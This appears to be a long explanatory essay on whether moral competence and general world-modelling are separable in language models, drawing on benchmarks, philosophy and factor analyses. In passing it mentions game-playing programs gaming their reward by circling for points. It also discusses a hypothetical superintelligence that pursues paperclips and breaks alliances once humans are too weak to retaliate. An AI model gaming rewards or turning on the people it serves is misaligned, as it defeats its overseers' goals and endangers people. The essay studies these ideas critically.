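# Are moral competence and general world-modelling ability separable in trained models?

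## What moral competence, world-modelling and separability mean

Large language models are programs that learn to write text from enormous collections of it. A single leading model can fix a program, explain a chemical reaction and advise a user on whether to tell a dying parent about a divorce. Whether a model can have some of these abilities without the others matters for AI safety. A model with sound judgement about people but no skill in chemistry or hacking would be of little use to someone planning an attack. Safety researchers worry about the reverse, a model that is technically brilliant but has poor moral judgement.

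Could anyone build a companion assistant that talks with people about family, illness and work but knows no chemistry, programming or biology, and would its moral judgement be any good? Language models already give personal moral advice to millions of users, as Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, so there is demand for it. Suppose a woman asks the companion whether she should stop her father, who has early dementia, from driving. What she ought to do depends partly on a medical fact, namely how the disease affects attention and reaction time. The assistant may need only a handful of such facts. Or a model may be able to weigh a case like this only because it has read about everything, chemistry included, which would be a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to build the companion.

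### How developers make and measure a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in text from the internet. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and after each batch of predictions the training program shifts them slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. All later training is called *post-training*. *Fine-tuning* continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Reasoning models* have had extensive reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they write out their working at length before they reply.

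Language models acquired moral judgement largely as a by-product of their training. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that people once expected to have to write moral theory into code or infer values from human choices. They note that pretraining on internet text, followed by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, turned out to be enough for at least a certain degree of moral reasoning. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models pick up most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, while post-training shapes how they organise and use it. The models that give fluent moral advice today were all pretrained on a very broad range of text, but this doesn't settle whether that breadth was necessary.

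A *benchmark* is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Much of the evidence on separability consists of correlations between benchmark scores across models. For example, a researcher might give forty models a chemistry exam and a test of moral dilemmas, then rank the models on each. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation describes a population of models, many of them built in similar ways. If every developer who spends more on pretraining also spends more on moral fine-tuning, the two scores will rise together even if nothing inside the models connects the two abilities.

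### Performance and competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. Its central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, and moral competence, which is the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations in the case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from its use on a given occasion.

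Haas and her co-authors think current tests measure only performance. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained why to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Models have been trained on nearly the whole internet, including the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, so a good answer may be a remembered one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses the roadmap's term for this, the facsimile problem, meaning that a model can imitate the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath. Models are also brittle. In one case the roadmap cites, they gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open replies.

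Another difficulty is what the roadmap calls moral multidimensionality. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is acceptable if the lie keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge has to take the party into account and ignore the day, and a test with one fixed version of each question cannot check for either. The last difficulty is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and professions, so a single answer key will misjudge some reasonable answers. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

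The separability question is more interesting for moral competence than for moral performance. A printed list of ten thousand dilemmas with approved verdicts has perfect moral performance on those cases and no model of the world, so performance on familiar cases is easy to separate from everything else. But the companion will meet cases that nobody has written down, and only competence would help with those.

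Some researchers have begun to test for moral competence by checking whether a model's choices have the structure that competence should produce. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using pairs drawn from seven kinds of moral violation. Anyone who is really weighing wrongs should be transitive, so if they judge betrayal worse than disobedience and cruelty worse than betrayal, they should also judge cruelty worse than disobedience. Under the most lenient of three tests, 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When each model's answers were averaged over all the sets, four of the five models looked transitive, with nearly the same sensible ranking, but that ranking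 did not match the individual sets. Benchmark scores are also averages, so correlations built from them may be misleading in the same way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single test does not prove whether a model has an ability, whether it passes or fails. A model may fail because of the answer format. Wasson and colleagues read each model's first word with reasoning switched off, and they note that people also reverse moral choices when the order or framing changes.

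### What the usual tests leave out

Before the roadmap appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar's group had started to examine what moral tests measure. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. Almost all of them gave the model a case in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant features. By their count, only one made the model extract those features from a raw stream of information. All but one scored verdicts, about half asked for any justification, and only three checked whether a model notices that it needs to know more before judging.

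Each omission matters for the companion. People in trouble do not describe their lives as tidy vignettes, and they often leave out the deciding fact. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares moral verdicts with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, so we would not call it good at mathematics.

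The same paper reports two experiments on six models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. In the first, 590 people compared pairs of answers to twelve published vignettes, without being told which came from models and which from lay people. They judged the answers on spotting the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and seeing what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five, and GPT-4o did better on four. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new vignettes, removed the morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were then significantly worse than lay people at spotting the relevant features. Professional philosophers, added for comparison, did no better than the lay people. Twelve cases is a small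 sample, and judges may have responded to style, but the change in results suggests that models did well on the earlier tests in good part because those tests made the relevant features easy to spot.

Newer models have probably closed much of that gap. Kilov and colleagues later built 1,000 cases and asked eight 2026 models to list the morally relevant features of each, with and without added noise such as distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The noise often changed the number of features listed, but their content stayed similar. The clean and noisy lists scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for similarity, compared with about 0.6 for lists from unrelated cases. A model with only half a billion parameters often dropped to the level of unrelated cases. The method detects distraction but not error, since a model that produced the same list for every case would score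 perfectly.

### Knowledge, reasoning and conduct

Moral competence has several parts, and a model may have some without the others. *Moral knowledge* is recognising what people count as right or wrong. *Moral reasoning* is weighing the considerations in a particular case. *Moral conduct* is what the model does when it acts. In the driving case, the companion needs moral knowledge to recognise that people think it wrong to humiliate a parent or endanger strangers. It needs moral reasoning to decide which matters more, given the daughter's account of the facts. Its moral conduct would include what it does if the father himself asks it to book the car's service without telling her.

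Zhu and Lazar found a gap between knowledge and reasoning. They asked models to write marking criteria for moral dilemmas, as professional philosophers had done for an existing benchmark. Criteria written by three frontier models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, and those written by four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covered 81 to 86 percent, so the two groups differed little in knowledge. On ordinary analyses of the same dilemmas, the small models scored 54 to 58 percent and the frontier models 68 to 72 percent. Zhu and Lazar attribute the low scores partly to over-specific wording in the philosophers' criteria, and an automated judge did the matching, so the gap in analysis scores may be smaller than it looks. Still, the small models seem to have known most of the relevant considerations but used fewer of them unprompted.

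A model's stated values can also be a poor guide to how it judges particular cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which each model answered consistently within a questionnaire. But the abstract values the models endorsed accounted for 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent in people.

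Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, separates analytical competence, which covers knowing and reasoning, from practical competence, the disposition to act accordingly, and argues that either can exist without the other. A person may know what is right and not care to do it, or be very bad at moral argument and still reliably act decently. A builder might accept a companion that argues badly but acts decently, as long as it did so reliably, but the evidence on reliability is discouraging. Libert and colleagues put nine frontier models in charge of simulated jobs, including monitoring a chemical plant with a developing leak and an instruction to wait for legal review. Rewording the scenario without changing any morally relevant fact changed the rate at which a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. Success in one job did not predict success in another.

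Some philosophers reserve the term "moral competence" for beings that have motives and care about others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that current language models lack moral competence in this sense. Experiments on trained models provide evidence about moral competence in a weaker sense, the ability to respond to morally relevant considerations.

*Social reasoning* is the related ability to infer what people believe, want, feel and mean. Its best-studied part is theory of mind, the attribution of mental states. In a standard test, someone puts an object in a drawer and leaves the room, and then another person moves it. The test-taker must say where the first person will look for it. Con artists are good at this sort of inference, so social reasoning is not enough for moral competence. But it does seem necessary for most of the companion's work, because whether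 a remark was cruel depends on what the speaker meant.

### World-modelling and its stand-in

World-modelling ability is the ability to represent how things work and predict what will happen, across many subjects. Researchers seldom measure it directly. Instead, they use *general capability*, meaning whatever a broad set of benchmarks measures, as a rough proxy. A model can recall a textbook answer without being able to predict what happens when the set-up changes, so here too performance can differ from competence. Answer formats, prompt wording and length limits also affect scores for reasons unrelated to world-modelling ability.

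Two further problems affect separability. The first is that the batteries mainly test examination subjects, mathematics and programming, and contain little on how people react to things, such as how a brother will take a letter about the inheritance. A model could do badly on them and still understand family life very well. A weak link between moral scores and general scores would then show that moral judgement does not need *technical* knowledge, but would leave open whether it needs a rich model of people. The companion must have that model in any case. It is supposed to lack one region of the world's facts, and the practical question is how much moral judgement depends on those facts. The second problem is that the general tests overlap with the moral ones. MMLU, a widely used battery of multiple-choice questions, has a section called Moral Scenarios, so a correlation between a moral test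 and MMLU is in small part a correlation between two moral tests.

### Three senses of separability

"Separable" can mean three things. Two abilities are *statistically* separable if, across many models, scores on one do not predict scores on the other. They are *functionally* separable if, within one model, someone can damage or change one and leave the other intact. They are *developmentally* separable if training can produce one without the other. A builder could make the companion developmentally, by keeping chemistry and the rest out of the training text, or functionally, by removing them from a finished general model. Statistical separability gives the builder no method, because it only describes models that already exist.

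People often take evidence for one sense of separability as evidence for another, but none of the senses follows from the others. Suppose every developer improved moral judgement and chemistry at the same pace, in networks where the two occupy different parameters. Scores on the two would correlate almost perfectly across models, so statistical separability would fail. Functional separability would still hold, because an engineer could delete the chemistry without harming moral judgement. A new model trained without chemistry might also judge just as well, in which case developmental separability would hold too.

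The two abilities could have zero correlation across models even if both depended on a shared core, such as tracking causes and effects. This would happen if every tested model had enough of that core and the models differed only in how much moral fine-tuning and how much chemistry training they received, with the two amounts unrelated. Damage to the core would still ruin both abilities, and training that failed to build it could not produce either one.

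Two abilities can also be separable in the functional sense but not in the developmental sense. Broad knowledge might be necessary while moral judgement forms but not afterwards. In that case, removing chemistry from a finished model would leave its moral judgement intact, but a model trained without chemistry from the start would not develop moral judgement properly. The reverse is just as possible. A network trained on everything may store two abilities in the same parameters, a condition called *entanglement*, so that no one can remove either cleanly, even though a second network trained on only one of them would have learned it well.

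Moral competence and world-modelling may also be separable in only one direction. Capability without moral competence seems easy to find. A program can be superb at predicting the shapes of proteins and have no moral judgement, though such a program is hardly a broad world-modeller. A better candidate is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained, because it already has wide knowledge. Lazar describes a test in which his group raised the stakes of a statement step by step and checked whether a model's preferences rose accordingly. The pretrained model GLM 4.5 Base scored 10 percent, while the best post-trained models scored between 70 and 80 percent. Part of that difference may come from the pretrained model's trouble with answering questions at all. Moral competence without broad capability seems harder to find, because moral verdicts depend on facts.

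A correlation coefficient cannot show an asymmetry of this kind, because it is the same in both directions. A plot with one dot per model could show it, with dots in the corner for capable models with poor moral judgement and none in the corner for less capable models with good moral judgement. Even then, the second corner might be empty only because nobody had tried to build such a model. The companion also does not have to match a generalist to count as a success. An assistant that never works with a laboratory or a power grid, for example, needs no judgement about either. Lazar grants that restricting what a system can do, or where it works, narrows the range of moral situations it will face, although he thinks the restriction gives up a lot of value.

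## Theoretical arguments that the two must go together or can come apart

Moral verdicts depend on facts, and the main theoretical objection to something like the companion starts from there. It has no standard name, but "the dependence argument" will do:

1. To judge a case well, a model has to foresee what each option would bring about and work out what the people involved believe, want and feel.
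2. To do that for any case a user might bring, it needs a broad model of how the world works.
3. So broad moral competence requires broad world-modelling ability.

Suppose a man tells the companion that he cleans his bathroom every Sunday with bleach and an acidic limescale remover, poured on together because the two get it whiter than either does alone. His flatmate says the smell is unbearable and wants him to stop, and he asks whether she is being unreasonable. A companion that knows no chemistry can still tell that she is upset, that he feels unappreciated, and that whoever does all the cleaning has earned some say in how to do it. It might suggest that he open a window, or clean while she is at work. This would be kind, sensible advice about a smell, but it would be badly wrong. Bleach mixed with acid gives off chlorine, which damages the lungs, so he has to stop at once.

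The model's reasoning fails at one step, predicting how his cleaning will affect her. Given that prediction, it weighs the considerations correctly. But the missing fact also undermines its judgement of his character, because whether he was careless depends on what an ordinary person would know about bleach, and a model that lacks any knowledge of the danger cannot determine that.

### How much of the argument survives

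Brain research gives some support to the premise about foresight and mind-reading. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, cites a survey by Joshua May, Julia Haas and two colleagues, who concluded that no single brain area handles moral judgement. People use a network of areas that also do other work, such as tracing causes and consequences and inferring mental states. A machine might make moral judgements differently.

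Some duties seem to need no foresight. Someone who reads a flatmate's private letters has wronged her, whatever the letters contain. The same review quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who distinguishes *model-based* judgement, which works from a representation of what an action causes, from *model-free* judgement, which attaches a value directly to the action because of past reinforcement. A companion trained to treat mixing cleaning products as forbidden would give the man the right answer without representing the gas that the mixture produces. It would also forbid harmless mixtures, and it would not warn someone who brings a barbecue indoors to warm the flat unless a developer had anticipated that case too. This is moral performance without moral competence, since the danger to the flatmate plays no part in the answer. Broader duties, such as the duty not to endanger people, can't be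 applied without facts about what is dangerous.

A model could also ask for the fact it lacks. The companion could ask the man to check the labels for a warning about mixing, and he could read it out. But it has to suspect a problem first, because a companion that asked about every object in every message would be unbearable. It therefore needs a rough sense of which things in a house can hurt people. That takes far less knowledge than chemistry does, and perhaps no more than a careful twelve-year-old has. The survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that researchers have seldom tested for this.

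The premise about breadth is easier to challenge, because it applies only to a model that must handle any case. An assistant that helps families plan funerals needs to understand grief, money, religion and siblings, but hardly anything about solvents. The companion needs broader knowledge because its users choose the topics. Its developer could tell it to decline questions about chemicals, but the man's message looks like a quarrel over a smell, and a model has to know something about bleach to recognize that it should decline. The companion could instead pass factual questions to a reference work or a second system, though it would still need to know when to do so.

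A weaker conclusion still holds. To judge well over a range of cases, a model needs a good understanding of people, enough general knowledge to notice when an unknown fact could change the verdict, and some way of getting such facts, though it need not store them. The facts are also basic. The companion can give the right advice once it knows that the mixture makes a poisonous gas, and knowing the reaction equation or how to make the gas in quantity adds nothing to the moral case. So the argument gives a reason to think that moral competence needs wide knowledge, but very little reason to think that it needs deep technical skill.

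The argument also covers only what a finished model needs when it gives advice, and learning to give good advice might take more. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, ethical responsiveness would be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Experiments on trained networks can test this prediction about functional separability.

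### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument that intelligence and morality are separable comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to world-modelling ability plus the ability to use it. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible.

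Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a powerful system any goal they liked.

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, but Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future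 pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays to avoid pain on the days he cares about.

Dung points out that critics often misread the orthogonality thesis as a claim about moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

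Such a machine would probably have to know a good deal about morality, at least in the sense of knowing what people count as right and wrong. People act on their moral views, so without this knowledge it could not predict which of its plans would lead to lawsuits, strikes or sabotage. The orthogonality thesis thus separates capability from moral conduct, but capability in human affairs still requires moral knowledge, which a program that only predicts protein shapes can do without.

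The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has described how the tie might extend to conduct as well. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that an intelligent agent can know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be their duty without being motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first and third assumptions have considerable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths and 41 percent towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung replies that the link is a rule about when to call something a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a philosopher who accepts the link will conclude that the machine never truly judged killing to be wrong, but the outcome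 is the same. This reply works against the conceptual version of the link, but not against evidence that learning about morality tends to cause moral motivation.

Dung argues on empirical grounds that, in standard reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward and can use the same methods to make a system good at pursuing almost any reward. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because circling earned points. Dung leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real tasks, and whether the argument extends beyond reinforcement learning. Both questions arise for language models because they acquire much of their ability by predicting text that people wrote.

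The possibility of an intelligent, amoral machine also doesn't show how likely developers are to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for inferring that such machines are likely from the claim that they are possible. Developers need to know what actual training methods tend to produce, which the orthogonality thesis was never meant to settle.

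### Would smarter agents be more cooperative?

Some people expect intelligence to bring good conduct for more practical reasons. They argue that more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, and that AI systems will face the same problems of deception and aggression that people face, so these systems will form alliances that benefit every member. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several arguments it calls dubious. Bostrom's paper offers some support for it, in the point that an agent others cannot trust will miss out on good deals. Such an agent may therefore have reason to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, provided that others can verify the change.

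But the same self-interest gives an agent reason to break the alliance once its partner is useless or too weak to retaliate. People might often be in that position relative to a much more capable machine. An agent may also cooperate very well with its allies against everyone else. And if it cooperates only because cooperation benefits it, it lacks moral competence even while it behaves well, because other people's interests matter to it only as means to its own ends.

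Dung, in a blog summary of his paper, mentions a historical version of the argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence, because the regime persecuted many of these scientists, and they did not need exceptional intelligence to oppose it.

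People naturally assume that intelligence brings morality, which is a reason to be wary of the idea. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants, of how people judge the morality of intelligent machines. In two pilot studies, participants who read about a breakthrough in an AI system's intelligence rated the system as more moral, though also more dangerous. Myers and Everett accept that more capable deployed models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

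### What studies of people can contribute

Writers on AI often cite psychopaths as proof that someone can know right from wrong and not care. The standard reference is *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a small Dutch study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser. The researchers presented 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men with 21 dilemmas about harming one person to help others. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than with their own hands, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. The psychopaths were not highly intelligent, since the seven with recorded IQ scores averaged 82.

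The men were asked "Would you X?", a question about choice as much as judgement. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both what was acceptable and what they would do. Psychopathic traits were associated with different choices but not different judgements. This supports the popular reading, but it fits poorly with the Dutch result, where the "would you" question revealed no difference.

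Larger reviews suggest that moral judgement in psychopathy is mostly intact. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at only 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. But there are more specific gaps. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found impaired judgement about frightening people but very little impairment in judgement about injuring them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, reports that psychopathy is reliably associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms.

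The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that psychopaths make real moral judgements. His *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments in which words such as "murder" automatically triggered a negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy. The effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, although unpleasant words with no moral content still triggered the response. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. On his view, they are closer to performing without moral competence than to having that competence but lacking the motivation to act on it.

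The evidence on intelligence is less consistent. A common measure is the Defining Issues Test, which presents dilemmas and scores how much weight people give to principled considerations, such as human rights, over self-interest or obedience. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development*, academically able pupils tend to score higher, but ability does not consistently predict moral judgement, and many studies treat giftedness and intelligence as the same thing. A study of 129 German primary-school children found no correlation between intelligence and moral reasoning. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes research in which more able people endorsed every moral value measured less strongly. These findings may not conflict, because how strongly people endorse values is different from how well they reason about them.

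The review also describes patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal language and intelligence but never learned social conventions or moral rules. They are a better counterexample to Railton's hypothesis than the psychopaths are, because their moral learning itself failed while their general ability developed.

This human evidence does not transfer directly to trained networks. Psychopathy involves weak emotional responses to other people's distress, and nobody has shown that a language model's conduct depends on a comparable mechanism. A model learns what people think is wrong largely from text, and later training shapes what it does with that knowledge. At most, the human cases prove that one kind of learner can have moral knowledge without acting on it. The correlations with intelligence also come from human minds, which Bostrom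 notes form a tight cluster among all possible minds, with nearly identical brains. Models vary in size, data and training. Intelligence tests also do not measure whether someone lacks a whole area of ordinary knowledge. Even people with very low scores have usually spent years around stoves, stairs and cleaning products, so comparisons between people provide almost no evidence about a model that understands quarrels but does not know what bleach does.

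## Factor analyses of language model benchmarks

Comparisons between language models are more relevant, and there are thousands of models to compare. Factor analysis comes from research on human intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces it to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others that seemed largely unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the *positive manifold*. Spearman attributed it to a single general intelligence. Language models show the same pattern, usually more strongly than people do. This suggests, but does not establish, that a model which is good at everything else will be good at ethics too.

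### How to extract a general factor

A factor analysis starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more than one on which all the models score between 70 and 80 percent.

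The next step is to choose a weight for each test so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would inflate the variance. The resulting sum is the *first principal component*. If all its weights are positive, it looks like a measure of general ability. Ren and colleagues used such a component as their capability score when they examined safety benchmarks.

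Suppose that there are k tests and that every pair correlates at r. All the tests are then in the same position, so each gets the same weight, 1/√k. The plain sum of the k standardised scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. Multiplying by the square of the weight, 1/k, gives 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance in the table is k, since each column contributes 1, so the first component explains this share of it:

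(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 1.4)/3, or 80 percent. With more tests, the share falls towards r. In real data the correlations differ, but putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share the first component could have, which can be used to check published results.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the first component of even three unrelated tests would explain a third of the variance. In a small sample, chance correlations push that figure higher. Researchers therefore run a *parallel analysis*, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components of the real data that explain more variance than their random counterparts.

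Principal components only summarise the scores, whereas *factor analysis* assumes that each score is the sum of contributions from a few unobserved abilities, called factors, and an error specific to the test. In symbols, x = Lf + e, where x is a model's scores, f is its level on each factor, e is the errors, and L holds the *loadings*, which measure how much each test depends on each factor. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis in effect assumes that the errors are zero, so the effects of a strange answer format end up in the components. In the example with three tests, factor analysis attributes 70 percent of the variance to the general factor and treats the other 30 percent as specific to the individual tests. Principal component analysis of the same scores gave 80 percent, so figures from the two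 methods are not directly comparable.

When a factor analysis has more than one factor, the data do not determine where the axes should lie, so researchers can rotate them to make the factors easier to interpret. As a result, one researcher may describe a set of scores as a large general factor with some smaller ones, and another may describe the same scores as several correlated factors.

### One factor or several

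The rotation used in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) divided a strong general dimension among three factors, which makes the results look like evidence against a general factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities are not monolithic. They interpreted the three factors as comprehension (33 percent of the variance), language modelling, meaning the prediction of text (31 percent), and reasoning (17 percent). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, though a second method gave much the same grouping. The general dimension shows in the average correlation between tasks, 0.56, which by the formula above implies a first principal component with at least about 58 percent of the variance.

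The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while the next best model scored 1.0. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse text prediction (−0.50). So post-training may improve one ability while worsening another, although the tuned models also differed from the others in other ways.

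*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a far larger sample. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed those that were too similar, which left 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and academic knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A structure with a general factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading fit the scores, but the four broad abilities that Ilić and Gignac had expected, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, did not. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. A principal component analysis of the same scores would have given at least 75 percent.

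The research organisation Epoch AI compared how newer benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test does. This is one reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have been run on all of them, so Epoch AI uses models that have been run on several to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty, then places every model on a single scale.

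Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a little structure beyond general capability. The first principal component of the index's data explains about half the variance, and the second is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models score high on the second component if they are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It was nicknamed "Claude" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's. If Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, as the post suggests, that focus did not automatically produce exceptional mathematical ability.

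The general factor still appears in more recent models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has started to break up. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. For each period, he ran a principal component analysis on four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 80 percent among the seven that followed. After September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64 percent.

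That last figure comes from four models. Unrelated scores on four tests would give a first component of roughly 60 percent by chance with that many models, so the result is compatible with no general factor, but the sample is so small that it is also compatible with a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample cannot confirm a second factor. When he instead pooled the models, adding them one at a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90 percent throughout. The older tests had also become too easy by then. If every model gets nearly full marks for arithmetic, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate with other scores.

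Krakauer also argues for specialisation from a battery of five tests. After he removed the first component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, as if gains in one ability came at the expense of another. Most of this pattern results from removing the component. The five tests had almost equal weights in it, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model with a clearly positive leftover score on one test must have a negative one on at least one other. The average correlation will therefore be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The pairs that remained positive are more informative, and they include competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and programming with school arithmetic (0.53).

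### Searching for more dimensions

Kearns suspected that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes logic, counting and sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size accounted for about 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then added model size to the analysis as a separate influence on each ability and let scores follow an S-shaped curve. The new analysis produced three more even factors instead of a dominant one, and they accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance.

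Kearns attributes this to including size, but his own comparison suggests that the S-shaped curve is responsible. With the curve and no information about size, the split was 41, 37 and 14 percent. Percentage scores flatten out near the guessing level and again near full marks, and in an analysis that assumes straight lines, this shared bend may appear as a shared ability. Size clearly still matters, since the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted its effect from each task.

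Another approach is to define the abilities in advance. The ADeLe Team (*Nature*, 2026) defined 18, including reasoning, comprehension, attention and knowledge of various sciences, each with a written scale for how much of the ability a question demands. The team rated thousands of questions, plotted how often each of 15 models succeeded at each level of demand, and used the resulting profiles to predict success on tasks not used to build them. Given a question that a model got right and another that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher chance of success to the one it got right 73 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These predictions suggest that a single score loses information, but they do not prove that the 18 abilities are separate inside a model.

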